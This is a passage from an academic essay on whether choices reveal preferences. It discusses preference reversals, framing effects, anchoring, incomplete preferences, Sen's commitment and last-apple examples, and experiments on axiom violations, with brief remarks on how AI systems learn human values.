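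In a 2024 draft of *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke and colleagues called many well-known anomalies special cases of this weak response. In the 2026 version, they argue that it links several of these anomalies, a claim that is easier to defend. The weak response can't explain why people respond to things that should make no difference, such as the wording of a choice.

### Choosing the costs to fit

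An analyst who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look sensible, which is the weakness of this approach. If Ana ignores sauces, the analyst can say that checking them costs 0.3, but she would make the same choices if she didn't care about sauces at all. Matějka and McKay's formula depends on measuring information by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for given prior expectations, other measures of the cost of information can reproduce any model in which people maximise utility plus a random disturbance. Choice frequencies alone may therefore not be enough to determine that cost.

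Defenders reply that evidence other than choices can show how much time and effort thinking takes. Lieder and Griffiths recommend first specifying the mental steps and the time and effort they require, then working out the best rule and testing its predictions about response times as well as choices. Experimenters can also watch people gather information. Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson and colleagues (2006) had participants choose between rows of hidden numbers, which they could click to reveal one at a time. A model that weighed the likely benefit of each click against the time it took predicted much of what participants looked at.

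This reply answers the charge that the view is untestable, but some of the tests have produced evidence against the view's stronger form. Lieder and Griffiths report that when people judge whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for speed and accuracy, they gather more evidence than the best strategy requires. In the 2025 experiments, multiplying the payments by ten barely changed people's uncertainty or their responses, whereas Matějka and McKay's model implies that people attend more closely when the stakes are higher. The participants may already have been trying as hard as they could, but in that case they were limited by ability rather than by a choice to save effort. Enke and Graeber also found that the time people spent on the survey was largely unrelated to their uncertainty. The evidence that people simplify hard problems is therefore much better than the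 evidence that they simplify them optimally.

### Which choices are better evidence

An observer can accept the weaker claim and still use it to decide which choices to trust. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends resource rationality for AI systems that learn people's values, partly because it gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Other researchers, including Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, design such systems to account for limits on people's planning.

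An observer can use the softmax rule to work out how much more weight to give a careful choice than a hasty one. Suppose the observer thinks Ana is equally likely to prefer curry or soup, in either case by one unit. If she then takes the curry, the odds that she prefers it become exp(β) to 1. That is about 2.7 to 1 if she chose hastily (β = 1) and 20 to 1 if she chose carefully (β = 3), so one careful choice of curry is as much evidence as three hasty ones.

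A slow choice isn't always a careful one, though. People tend to take longer when two options are almost equally good, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' timed choices illustrated, so a long hesitation may mean only that Ana doesn't much mind which she gets. It is safer to compare the same choice in an easier and a harder form. If Ana starts picking the better sauce when the canteen prints the sauces in large letters, she cared about sauces all along, but if her choice stays the same, she probably didn't.

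Similarly, an employee enrolled in a pension by default may have given it no thought, so her enrolment is weak evidence of what she wants. Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a company that for a time had no default and required new employees to answer yes or no within 30 days. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up themselves. Those answers are better evidence of what employees want than whether they stay with a default, although a deadline can make people answer without thinking hard.

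## The view that preferences are formed in the act of choosing

Making employees answer yes or no about a pension reveals their preference only if they already have one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and later the economist Robert Sugden, doubted that people facing such choices usually have a settled preference. They thought people often put an answer together from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different question might have led to a different answer.

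In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks many preferences are like the last umpire's calls, formed in the act of choosing. His claim is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, houses and surgery, so it is compatible with Ana already knowing that she prefers curry to soup.

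### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The main evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

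Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because a student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. In their model, each student has one true preference but sometimes reports the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the model fits the answers only if p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can never be more than 0.25. The model is crude, because it gives everyone the same error rates. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%, a difference that careless mistakes alone would be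 unlikely to produce.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the risk, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chances of winning matter more. One student defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. The experimenter replied that his chance of winning was much less than one half, and the student admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds, which were 7 to 29.

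In a smaller experiment with real payouts, an interviewer tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six gave way quickly, three changed an answer only after the interviewer explained how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, but preferred to play the safe bet. Lichtenstein talked him through a series of trades in which she sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet and bought the safe bet back for 401, which left her 149 points ahead. He laughed and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. But he still thought the long shot was worth more than 399 points, and still said he would be happier playing the safe bet. If one of his answers had been a slip, he should have been able to say which.

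Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, seven of them dealers, played with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports that when players chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The game also included bets that lost money on average. When players chose the long shot from a pair of these, they were willing to pay more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet 76% of the time. Inflating prices to drive a bargain, or to keep more bets to play, would not explain this second result.

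### Grether and Plott's attempt to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that preference reversals threatened any theory in which people maximize something. In 1979 they published experiments designed, in their words, "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen ways in which the effect might be irrelevant to economics, including the possibility that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They paid real money, varied the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. When people chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time with no money at stake and 70% of the time with real money.

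A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing bring out different preferences. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash that fell between their two prices. If the student in the interview, for example, had taken 475 points over a long shot he had priced at 550, his price would have been too high by the standard of his own choices. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and in nearly two thirds of all the reversals the only mismatch was an overpriced long shot.

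Most of these people would therefore pass a test of transitivity that used only their choices. But their prices give a different ranking, and calling the long shot "overpriced" doesn't make the choice ranking the true one. Slovic describes a highway safety problem in which choosing looks like the more distorted method. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing number to make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to look for a good reason, and saving lives is an easy one to give.

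### The disease problem

People's answers can also change when only the wording of the options changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths.

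| Wording | Took the certain result | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 28% |
| 400 people will die | 22% | 78% |

The framing effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgements. They found a moderate average framing effect, 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw each version, and signs of publication bias.

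The two versions may not give the same information. The certain option mentions only the people saved in one version and only the deaths in the other, while the gamble mentions both good and bad outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, concluded that this mismatch partly explains the framing effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 Americans, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions of both options, and still found a framing effect. The remaining effect is hard to explain if people had a settled attitude to risking lives.

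### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

The evidence so far has been that people contradict themselves or each other. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that a person's answers can be consistent and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. They showed 55 business students some ordinary products and asked whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products.

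| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth of students | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

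Ariely and colleagues explain this with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and his number is 25. His preferences don't determine whether he would pay $25 for the average wine, but he has to answer, and he says yes. To be consistent with that precedent, he must also value the rare wine at more than $25, and any price he later states for either bottle must be above $25.

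The same thing could happen to the shopper who buys rolls and coffees. Suppose she has no idea how many rolls a coffee is worth to her, but a chance event makes her think of the number three, and she sticks to it. Her purchases will then maximize r + 3c, where r is the number of rolls and c the number of coffees, so they will pass GARP at any prices. If the number had been one, her purchases would have maximized r + c and also passed. But with $12 to spend, rolls at $1 and coffees at $2, she buys six coffees in the first case and twelve rolls in the second. GARP compares her purchases only with each other, so it can't detect that they all depend on a chance event. An observer could detect this only by comparing her with similar shoppers who started from a different number.

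Experience did not remove the effect in the laboratory. Ariely and colleagues had 132 people at MIT listen to an unpleasant 30-second shriek. They first asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants then named their own price, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between them had not closed after nine rounds.

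In a similar experiment that used social security numbers, people with high numbers demanded more money to listen to the noise, but they ranked it no differently among annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was spoiled. That suggests they had a fairly stable sense of how bad the noise was but no stable rate for converting it into dollars. The problem also arises when no money is involved. In another experiment, people decided how long they would listen to the noise to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

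Later attempts have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries, so a threefold gap is probably unusual. The point about GARP still holds, because the test would miss a large gap as easily as a small one.

### Having no preference, and having no opinion

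If people often have no preference until somebody asks, some of them should say they have none when given that option. Having no preference is different from being indifferent, though the two are easy to confuse. If Ana is indifferent between two jobs, an extra $100 a year for one of them should make her take it. If she can't compare the jobs, she may still be unable to choose.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) had participants choose repeatedly between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a random device. The known odds improved from one choice to the next, so someone with complete preferences should be indifferent between the bets at one point at most. Many participants used the device several times in a row, which suggests that their preferences were incomplete. The main rival explanation is that some of them may have had complete preferences and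 liked to hedge by randomizing.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from the rankings they did give. About 40% of participants left some pairs unranked, though they did so infrequently. When the experimenters made people choose, their choices became less consistent. That fits Slovic's view, since people who have no ranking to consult must invent one. But the experiment also limits how far the view applies, because these people could rank most of the gambles.

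The political scientist Philip Converse found something similar when he compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's earlier answer was a poor guide to the later one. The answers from 1956 also predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held fixed opinions and most of the others were answering more or less at random, to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could make people with steady opinions look just as unstable.

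Both explanations probably apply to some people, and they call for different remedies because a clearer question helps only someone who already has an opinion. The distinction also matters for the ratings used to train AI systems. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in these ratings.

### The reply that people discover their preferences

Plott came to think that preference reversals, including those of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, were temporary and due to inexperience. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. Their first answers may be impulsive, but with repetition they settle on what they really want.

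Market experiments provide some support for this view. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of these experiments was published in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), though Collins and James (2015) say it reduced reversals rather than eliminated them.

John List (2003) found evidence outside the laboratory, at a sports card show. He gave each person one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, because chance would have given half of them the one they liked less. Only 23% of ordinary visitors swapped, compared with 45% of professional dealers. Among the visitors, those who made at least six trades a month swapped 47% of the time and the rest only 7%. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard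 (2010) ruled out, in their own experiment, the explanation that people who like trading simply become frequent traders. They made randomly chosen participants trade in practice rounds, and those participants were no longer reluctant to trade afterwards.

This is good evidence that reluctance to part with a souvenir is not a lasting taste. It is weaker evidence that practice uncovers an existing preference, because the traders may have learned that swapping is safe rather than which souvenir they like. Ariely and colleagues' auctions show how easily an observer could mistake other effects of practice for the discovery of a preference. Groups of six to eight people bid against each other to hear the unpleasant noise for money. Within each group, the bids moved closer together over nine rounds, as they might if people were discovering what the noise was worth. But groups that had started from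 10 cents received an average of 8 cents per sound, groups that had started from a dollar received 59 cents, and the two kinds of group showed no sign of converging.

Plott's hypothesis is also of little use for choices that people cannot practice. Most people choose a pension or an operation only a few times in their lives, whereas a collector may make hundreds of trades.

### The rational agent inside

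Behavioural economists who want to correct people's errors must assume that people would have consistent preferences without those errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this the model of an inner rational agent, who has sound preferences but can act only through an error-prone human being. They object that psychologists have found no such agent.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. It also describes a "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention and self-control. The SuperReasoner might also choose by position, because Joe's choices don't depend on a false inference or a misunderstanding of what cake is. Cake appeals to Joe more when it is in front of him, and it could appeal to the SuperReasoner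 more for the same reason.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defines a mistake as a departure from what a perfect reasoner with the same aims would choose, because Joe may have no aim that settles the matter. Sugden is content with that result, since he would judge policy without relying on preferences. Bernheim and Rangel can accept it too, because their method already allows gaps in the ranking. But an economist who wants to arrange the display to suit Joe's true preference cannot accept it.

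Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. He argues that preferences are useful to economists as evidence of what is good for people, and that removing a particular mistake makes them better evidence, even if the person never had a complete and consistent ranking. For example, we can correct the preference of a shopper who thinks branded headache tablets are stronger without knowing her other preferences. His argument is less helpful for Joe, who has no false belief to correct, so anyone who wants to know which dessert is better for him will need evidence other than his choices.

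## The view that people act on commitments, norms and reasons

Joe's choices are hard to interpret because he may have no settled preference between cake and fruit. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people with settled preferences can be hard to interpret too, because they sometimes act on principle and choose something that is worse for them.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objects to how economists infer self-interest from choice. They define a person's preference as whatever she chooses, and her personal utility as a numerical version of that preference. As long as her choices are consistent, she will appear to maximize her own utility, even if she is "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Sen thinks economists who do this ignore other sources of information about preferences and read too much into choices, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations,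 and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes a man feel sick and he tries to stop it for that reason, he acts from sympathy, because other people's suffering lowers his own welfare. If the news doesn't make him feel worse off, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, he acts from commitment. Someone who helps out of sympathy can still be doing what is best for herself. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is less of a problem for the standard theory, which is why commitment interested Sen more.

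In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first boy says, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about. Sen points out that this reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he wanted the large one and would have given it up out of politeness.

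The distinction between sympathy and commitment matters when economists use choices to measure welfare. Suppose Ana gives $20 a month to a shelter. An economist who treats this like any other purchase will infer that giving is worth at least $20 a month to her. That may be right if she gives out of sympathy, but if she gives because she thinks she ought to, she may just be $20 poorer. Her bank statement can't show which is the case. Sen adds that people can act from commitment even when the act is also best for them, provided they would have done it even if it weren't. A record of what Ana did can't show whether she would still have given if giving had been worse for her.

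Sen later went further and denied that people always pursue their own goals. He imagined an airline passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. A neighbour who wants to play a computer game asks him to lower the shade, and he does, though he thinks the game is silly. Critics objected that, on Sen's account, committed people would have to adopt other people's goals. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) defends Sen against this objection and argues that his view of rationality is compatible with explaining actions by beliefs and desires. The example seems to support the defence, because the passenger can refuse to pursue his own comfort at his neighbour's expense without wanting the game to go well.

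### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His best-known example is a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing when the fruit basket contains only one. When it contains two, he takes one.

If x is taking nothing, y is taking a particular apple and z is taking the other apple, the guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This breaks contraction consistency, which requires someone who picks an option from a menu to pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it. It also breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, since the guest reveals a preference for x over y at one dinner and for y over x at the other. No utility function can rank x above y and also y above x. Adding softmax noise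 doesn't resolve the conflict, because softmax keeps the ratio between the probabilities of x and y the same whether or not z is available.

The guest isn't confused, though, and a different motive could produce the same pattern. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon at an unfamiliar restaurant that offers only salmon and steak. He switches to steak when he hears that the chef also serves snails and frog's legs. He detests both, but takes them as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. Unlike the guest, who learns nothing new about the apple, the diner changes his beliefs about the steak when he learns of the longer menu.

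Bernheim and Rangel's method can't determine what the host should do for the guest. If the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate, the guest hasn't taken it. Under their test, which imagines somebody else choosing, "taking the last apple" is therefore part of the setting and not the option. The guest's two choices then conflict, and the method can't rank having the apple against having nothing. Yet anyone who knows about table manners can see that the host would presumably be doing him a favour by giving him the apple.

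### Norms and expectations

Jon Elster argued in 1989 that social norms guide people differently from rational choice. Rational choice is about outcomes, so its rules have the form "if you want this, do that". A norm is simply "do this" or "do this if others have done that". Shame and other people's disapproval help keep norms in force.

Elster describes a homeowner who would pay a neighbour's son $10 to mow his lawn, but would rather spend half an hour mowing it himself than pay $11. The same man refuses $20 to mow another neighbour's lawn of the same size. Judging by the first choice, half an hour's mowing has a cost to him of between $10 and $11, but judging by the second, the cost is more than $20. Thaler explained such cases by proposing that people give more weight to money they pay out than to money they fail to earn. Elster thought a norm against adults mowing their neighbours' lawns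 for money was a more likely explanation. An observer could test this by offering the man $20 for equally dull work that carries no stigma. He should refuse again if Thaler is right, but may well accept if Elster is.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out more exact conditions in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a person who follows a social norm knows that the rule exists and applies to her situation. She prefers to follow it only if she expects enough other people to follow it and believes that enough of them think she should, and perhaps that they would punish her if she didn't. Someone who would leave the last apple whatever other people did or thought is following a personal principle instead.

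If Bicchieri is right, people's behaviour can change without any change in what they like. Suppose the guest's hosts tell him that in their house the last apple goes to whoever reaches it first. He now takes it, although he likes apples no more than before. Researchers can ask people about their expectations, as they have done in later experiments on sharing money.

A norm can also survive when few people like it, if they overestimate how much others like it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton undergraduates thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were. If students drink partly to fit in, an observer who infers their tastes from how much they drink will also overestimate how comfortable they are with drinking.

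### Values without a common measure

A person can follow a norm and still have a complete ranking of the options. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use tools, respect strangers and love friends, and each way of valuing makes some actions appropriate and others inappropriate. For example, Ana might move to another city for an extra $10,000 a year, even though she will see much less of a friend. But she might refuse the same amount from someone who offered to pay her to see less of that friend. She would gain the same money and lose the same time with her friend in both cases, but in the second she would be treating the friendship as something to sell.

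The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two options incommensurable when no single unit can measure both, and incomparable when a person's preferences don't rank them at all. Incommensurable options can still be comparable. Ana may have no single unit that measures both money and friendship, but still be sure that losing a friend is worse than losing a dollar.

The main argument that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has developed in detail. Suppose Ana compares a job in a law firm with a job in an orchestra, and judges that neither is better. An extra $100 a year would make the law job slightly better, but she still would not judge it better than the orchestra job. If she had been indifferent between the original jobs, she would have preferred the law job with the extra $100,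 so the original jobs were not equal either.

One objection is that Ana doesn't know which job is better. That would explain why she can't say, but it doesn't explain as well why she still hesitates over the $100. Given two identical sealed boxes, she wouldn't know which held more, but she would immediately take the one with $100 taped to the lid. John Broome's objection is harder to answer. He argues that "better" is vague, much as "bald" is, so there may be no fact about which job is better even though no further relation holds between them. Ana's hesitation fits both his account and Chang's, which is that the jobs do stand in a further relation that she calls being "on a par".

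On either account, Ana's choices can look irrational. She might give up the improved law job for the orchestra job, because the orchestra job is no worse, and later give up the orchestra job for the original law job for the same reason. She would then have lost $100 a year, like the victim of a money pump. She can avoid this by refusing any job that is worse than one she has already given up. But then her choices depend on the jobs she has given up as well as those on offer, so an observer who sees only the current offers may misread her.

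A forced choice also reveals different things depending on why the ranking was missing. In some cases, more thought or information would lead Ana to a particular ranking. In others, she could reasonably settle on any of several rankings, and her choice shows only which one she settled on. In the hardest cases, nothing would lead her to a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who can't say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend.

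### Evaluating, weighing and deciding

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build these ideas into a model of choice for AI systems that learn what people value. They point out that a preference is only a ranking of one option above another and doesn't include the reasons for it. People's reasons usually involve richer concepts, such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty, which both describe and evaluate an option. In their model, a person first evaluates the options under each concept separately. She then combines these evaluations as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides what to do.

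Suppose a colleague asks Ana what she thinks of his letter for a job application. The letter is weak, and it is due tomorrow.

| What Ana could do | Honesty | Helpfulness | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the letter | Worst | Worst | None |
| Say that it is weak | Joint best | Middle | None |
| Explain how to fix it | Joint best | Best | An hour |

At the first stage Ana produces the table. To judge helpfulness, she has to figure out what her colleague is trying to achieve and whether each reply would help him achieve it. At the second stage she can rule out praise, because it is worse in two columns than saying the letter is weak and better in none. She then weighs an hour of her evening against her colleague's chances of getting the job, and thinks the hour is worth it. At the third stage she explains how to fix the letter.

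Now suppose he has already sent the letter and only wants to stop worrying about it. Praise is now the most helpful reply but still the least honest. If Ana has no way to weigh honesty against helpfulness here, the second stage leaves praise and criticism unranked. She still has to say something, and she may choose out of habit. If she praises the letter, an observer shouldn't conclude that helpfulness matters more to her than honesty.

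An observer who knew that Ana cared about honesty and helpfulness could work out what each required once the letter had gone, while one who knew only that she had ranked explaining above praising would have little idea what she would do. A simpler model would give each concept a fixed weight and add up the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always trade their values against each other, and doesn't explain why they make the trades they do.

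The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because if the weighing can change with the context, it can be made to fit almost any choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's concepts, and suggest that AI systems could learn some of these concepts from how people use words. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that even a survey needs such concepts. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to understand integrity well enough to choose questions about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness. Edelman and colleagues also concede that models of this kind are still mostly theoretical.

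### Writing the norm into the options

Daniel Hausman replies to Sen that preferences are overall judgements, so they already include a person's principles. On this view, Ana's donation shows that she prefers giving the $20 to keeping it, all things considered. Choices made from commitment therefore still reveal what people prefer, but not necessarily what makes them better off.

This reply succeeds, but it gives up the single ranking many economists want, one that describes both a person's welfare and her choices. A ranking that includes her principles can't do both. Hausman can accept this, since he treats preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single ranking to serve too many purposes, including these two. Sen suggested giving each person several rankings and a further ranking of those,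 which allows for a smoker, for example, who wishes she ranked cigarettes differently.

The last apple needs a second reply, because the guest's overall ranking seems to change in that case. Defenders of the theory say that Sen has described the options badly. The guest prefers an apple that leaves one for somebody else to nothing, and prefers nothing to the last apple. Those are three different options, and his ranking of them is consistent. The description only needs to include the fact that the apple is the last one; it doesn't have to mention manners. Designers of AI systems face a similar problem with reward functions that score each situation separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a function can't express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the situation includes the relevant history.

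The usual rejoinder, which Broome's reply to Temkin also faced, is that a theory free to redescribe options rules nothing out, so someone has to decide which differences count. An analyst describes the guest's apple as "the last one" rather than "the one on the left" because she knows the norm. This supports Sen's claim that consistency depends on something outside the choices.

Redescribing the options can still produce testable predictions. An analyst who settles on the description "the last one" in advance can predict that the guest will also leave the last pear, but will take the last apple if everyone else has gone home. But she needs to know something about manners to make these predictions, and an observer who has only the guest's choices could just as well start with "the one on the left".

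## Whether departures from the theory are mistakes or tastes

Sen's dinner guest would probably stand by his choices if somebody told him that they break an axiom, but Leonard Savage changed his own answers to a problem like Allais's when he noticed that they broke one. An observer who wants to know what people value has to tell such cases apart, because she should correct for mistakes but respect tastes.

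Suppose Ana has a ticket with a 90% chance of winning $25. She will sell it for $18, although such tickets pay $22.50 on average. If she accepts less because she dislikes risk, a friend who buys it for $19 does her a favour. If she doesn't mind risk and has misjudged what a 90% chance is worth, she has given up a ticket worth $22.50 to her for $19. Someone investing Ana's savings would also need to know which explanation is right, since Ana should give up returns for safety only if she really dislikes risk.

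Bernheim and colleagues call a choice "improvable" rather than a mistake because a sensible shortcut can still lead to a worse result. Ana makes no mistake when she ignores the sauces to save effort, but someone who could compare them effortlessly might choose better for her. The distinction matters little to an observer, because a choice made by mistake or by shortcut is a poor guide to what the person wants.

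### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Savage's change of mind suggests a simple test: show people where they have broken an axiom and see what they do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six axioms, drawn as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each axiom, they decided whether to let the rule determine a choice or to make it themselves, knowing that the decision might affect their pay. They then chose among gambles modelled on ones that had led people to break the axioms in earlier experiments. Whenever participants broke an axiom they had chosen to follow, they saw it next to their choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing.

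In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples, a black gamble offers a 20% chance of $10, a grey one a 40% chance of $6, and a white one a 20% chance of $7. White is plainly worse than black, so few people want it, but it can make black look good. Someone who chooses black when all three are available, but grey when white is missing, breaks what they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same rule that Sen's guest broke over the last apple.

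On average, about 85% of participants picked each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow. People might agree to any rule an experimenter shows them, so the list also included a bad version of each axiom. Under the bad version of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C would choose C over A. Only 11% picked the bad versions. But people who picked an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

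Participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had picked in 468 cases. They changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. The results varied a great deal between axioms. The last three columns of the table are percentages of conflicts, and they don't add up to 100 where a few people did something else.

| Axiom | What it requires | Picked it | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped it | Left the conflict |
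|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing a rejected option doesn't change the choice | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Taking A over B and B over C means taking A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | The same pair always gets the same choice | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | A gamble with better chances at every prize level wins | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
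| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third one changes nothing | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Changing a prize that both gambles share changes nothing | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Allais's choices break independence, so the overall figure of 47% is a poor guide to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment on independence alone, with 500 people. Three quarters picked the axiom and one quarter picked the reversed rule. Participants then changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with the reversed rule. Since people revised just as often to fit an absurd rule, revising a choice doesn't by itself prove that the choice was a mistake.

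More reflective participants were also less likely to change their gambles to fit the independence axiom. Those with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%, while those with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. Savage, who changed his choices to fit the axiom after careful thought, may therefore not be typical.

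Later researchers have often overlooked these differences. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) examined 86 papers that cite the study and found that 55 use it as evidence or motivation for treating broken axioms as mistakes. They also reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time and found that participants favoured the real axiom over its reverse in their revisions only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The data included only seven conflicts with the reversed consistency axiom, too few for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 new participants and confirmed the original result, though with smaller effects.

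One suggestion is that people may not recognise that they have broken the more complicated axioms, even when somebody points it out. This is plausible, and if it is right, someone not revising a choice is weak evidence that the choice reflects their tastes.

Even the result for irrelevant alternatives applies only to gambles. Sen's guest might well have chosen that axiom when it was presented as a rule about coloured circles. If he were then shown that he had broken it at dinner, he could reasonably reply that he had never meant it to apply to taking the last apple.

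### Giving people a reason to refuse

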